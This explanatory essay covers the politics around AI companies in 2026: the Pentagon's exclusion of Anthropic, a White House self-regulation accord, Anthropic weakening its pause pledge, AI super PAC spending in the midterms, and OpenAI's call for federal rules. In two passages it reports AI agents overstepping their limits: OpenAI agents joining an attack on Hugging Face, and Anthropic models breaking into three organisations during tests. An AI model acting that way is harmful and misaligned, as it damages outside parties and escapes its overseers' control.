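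The exclusion lasted, while the language and the legal measures became milder. The courts forced part of that change. The rest doesn't fit the prediction of fading retaliation very well, because the model assumes that attackers take a new loss each time they meet a surviving target. The Pentagon took most of its losses from the blacklist at the start, when it had to replace Claude. Anthropic's survival doesn't add to them, and each system the Pentagon moves to another supplier makes the exclusion easier to maintain.

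The Pentagon may also benefit from keeping the designation if it discourages other suppliers from asking for limits. Keeping it is safer now that officials can cite the appeals court's ruling in their favour.

The government was more flexible where excluding Anthropic would have harmed its own interests most. Michael himself said in May that officials across the government were treating Mythos as a separate matter because of what it could do for cybersecurity. CNBC reported that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks with the company collapsed, though the phase-out period allowed some continued use.

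Anthropic's new shareholders might make future attacks on the company riskier for the attackers. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which many people hold in their pensions, could buy up to 30% of the company's shares by the end of the year. Michael's interview annoyed Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who thought it was a bad day to criticise the company because its shares were falling. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and were at about $87 on the second. However, shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also fell sharply that day, so the interview probably had little to do with the drop.

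### An accord with the same administration

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the designation, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Anthropic kept fighting the designation in court.

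The signing is some evidence that hostility had eased, since an administration that wanted to destroy Anthropic would be unlikely to have invited it. But the accord covered the leading American AI companies, and leaving one out would have weakened it. Trump also didn't have to make concessions such as withdrawing the designation or buying anything from Anthropic.

Events over the summer better explain why the White House wanted an accord at all. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents made safety controls a concern for the whole industry and gave every company a reason to be seen accepting them. The White House could respond to the break-ins with an accord without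 changing its mind about Anthropic's contract terms.

### Anthropic survived, but one of its constraints weakened

After Hegseth announced his measures, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It seems to have held that position, since Michael was still complaining about its terms in November and would have had good reason to say so if the company had given in.

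Anthropic had already weakened a different commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

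The change probably wasn't a concession to Hegseth, though he issued his ultimatum the same day. A company doesn't rewrite such a policy in an afternoon, and the pause pledge had no bearing on what the military could do with Claude. The new condition is about competitors. The alignment tax had become too high, and Anthropic would probably have made the change even if nobody had retaliated against it.

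Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming this attitude. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but according to Mowshowitz it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company says it would lose to its rivals without this.

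Success may make restraint more expensive. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and many of its agreements require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. During a long pause, it would still be paying for computers while the models it sells fell behind. Anthropic could therefore survive as a company while gradually becoming less constrained. A model that sorts companies into two types can't represent that change.

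Amodei, by contrast, said on the day the shares began trading that a company that makes the right choices on safety and still succeeds will inspire others, which he calls "a race to the top". *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026) also describes AI safety researchers outside Anthropic's headquarters asking the company to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on outside evaluators, which gives Amodei's view some support. But a rival that copies the easier commitments may not copy the harder ones, and OpenAI made its promise just after its own agents had caused a serious incident.

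### The super PACs after the Bores primary

Leading the Future did not mount a second campaign like the one against Bores, and it spent little supporting candidates in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis, which found that the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

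| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred policy | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| General-election spending by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future has a higher success rate mostly because it backed candidates in safe seats. In its largest bet of the general election, its network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and she lost. Two Republicans it backed in competitive House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

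Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's. If the campaign against Bores was meant to keep people like him out of Congress, it succeeded in one district and failed in at least two others.

#### Did retaliation wear itself out?

Some of the network's donors pulled back. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees heavily criticized him following the Bores race. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. This is close to what the model predicts for retaliation that leaves the retaliator worse off. Brockman had paid for a campaign whose benefits any large AI developer would share, but he alone faced criticism from his colleagues.

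But Public First also pulled back from the general election, and it had not been attacking anyone, so a cause that affected both networks is more likely than exhaustion on one side. Leading the Future hadn't run out of money. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future had concentrated on primaries because it thought spending there did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Many districts are so safe for one party that the primary decides who represents them, so any group that wants influence in Congress would spend early.

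Public opinion is the obvious common cause. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and an endorsement from an AI group may now hurt candidates. In a poll of likely voters in three states, commissioned by a group that opposes AI super PACs, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew such a PAC had backed. People don't always vote as they tell pollsters they will.

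Much of voters' unease also concerned data centres and electricity bills, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centre construction. The kind of law Bores wrote wasn't the main concern. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. The poll question combined the two, so it can't show how many people cared about catastrophic risks.

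The Democrats' strong national result also makes it harder to tell how much AI politics affected these races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe voters rejecting Silicon Valley's donors, but also a wave that carried Democrats to victory in previously safe Republican states. Rutinel might have won without having written an AI bill, and Graham might have lost without help from an AI super PAC. Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, did not need the wave to win.

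Politicians whom the industry supports now also risk retaliation. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to counter the industry's groups, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and he lost his seat. It plans to oppose other industry-backed candidates. Its founders would call this prosocial punishment, but its targets could describe it much as Bores described the campaign against him.

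### What Bores says the campaign achieved

Bores told The Intercept that the spending in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". On election night, he called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". In September, he and his former chief of staff had launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that tries to give a shared agenda on AI to organisations that Democrats already trust. It had raised $10 million by then, aims to raise another $20 million in 2027 and is working in 11 battleground states, according to Gioino.

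The spending plausibly drew attention to AI, though Bores has an interest in saying so and attributes some of the later attention to the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned as he left that AI could kill everyone. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his election, and that 16 members of Congress had done so within about a week of Coxon's resignation. Everyone who had contacted him by then was a Democrat, and an AI law is unlikely to pass the Senate with Democratic votes alone.

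Public agreement with Bores may also have less political effect than it seems. Gioino cites a survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gioino compares this with gun control, where background checks have had close to 90% support for years but Congress has rarely acted.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Altman had asked the Senate to regulate AI in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". The company's new position looks like a victory for the people its president had spent money to oppose, though their persistence may not explain the change.

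The break-ins better explain the timing of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had discovered in July that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company in the same week as the announcement. This gave OpenAI a reason to welcome rules before someone imposed them.

The proposal's content also fits OpenAI's earlier attempt to have a federal safety agreement count as compliance with California's law. Leading the Future prefers a single national rule too. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it supports candidates in both parties who oppose a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI could therefore have moved closer to Bores on whether rules should be mandatory while still disagreeing with him about who should write them.

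Asking for a federal law also carries fairly little risk for OpenAI when Congress is unlikely to pass a strict one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If OpenAI supports a specific bill that goes against its interests, or accepts state laws until such a bill passes, that will be much stronger evidence of a real change.

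### Where pressure still pays

Hunt's arithmetic also explains why Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028 despite its losses. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so its opponents need to succeed only once. A few dozen friendly legislators can block or weaken a bill, so $54 million may be well spent even if the public dislikes the industry. This is a reason to buy access, but not necessarily to attack people. Access is also unreliable. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

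The clearest case of pressure continuing because it worked is in trade. The United States lost very little by making the threats that helped win concessions from Canada and South Korea. Despite South Korea's promise, American officials were reportedly preparing in November to investigate its digital rules. A target that gives in once shows that it can be pressured into concessions. But these disputes were mainly about taxes and competition, and no government has yet given up an AI safety law in a way that can be traced to such a threat.
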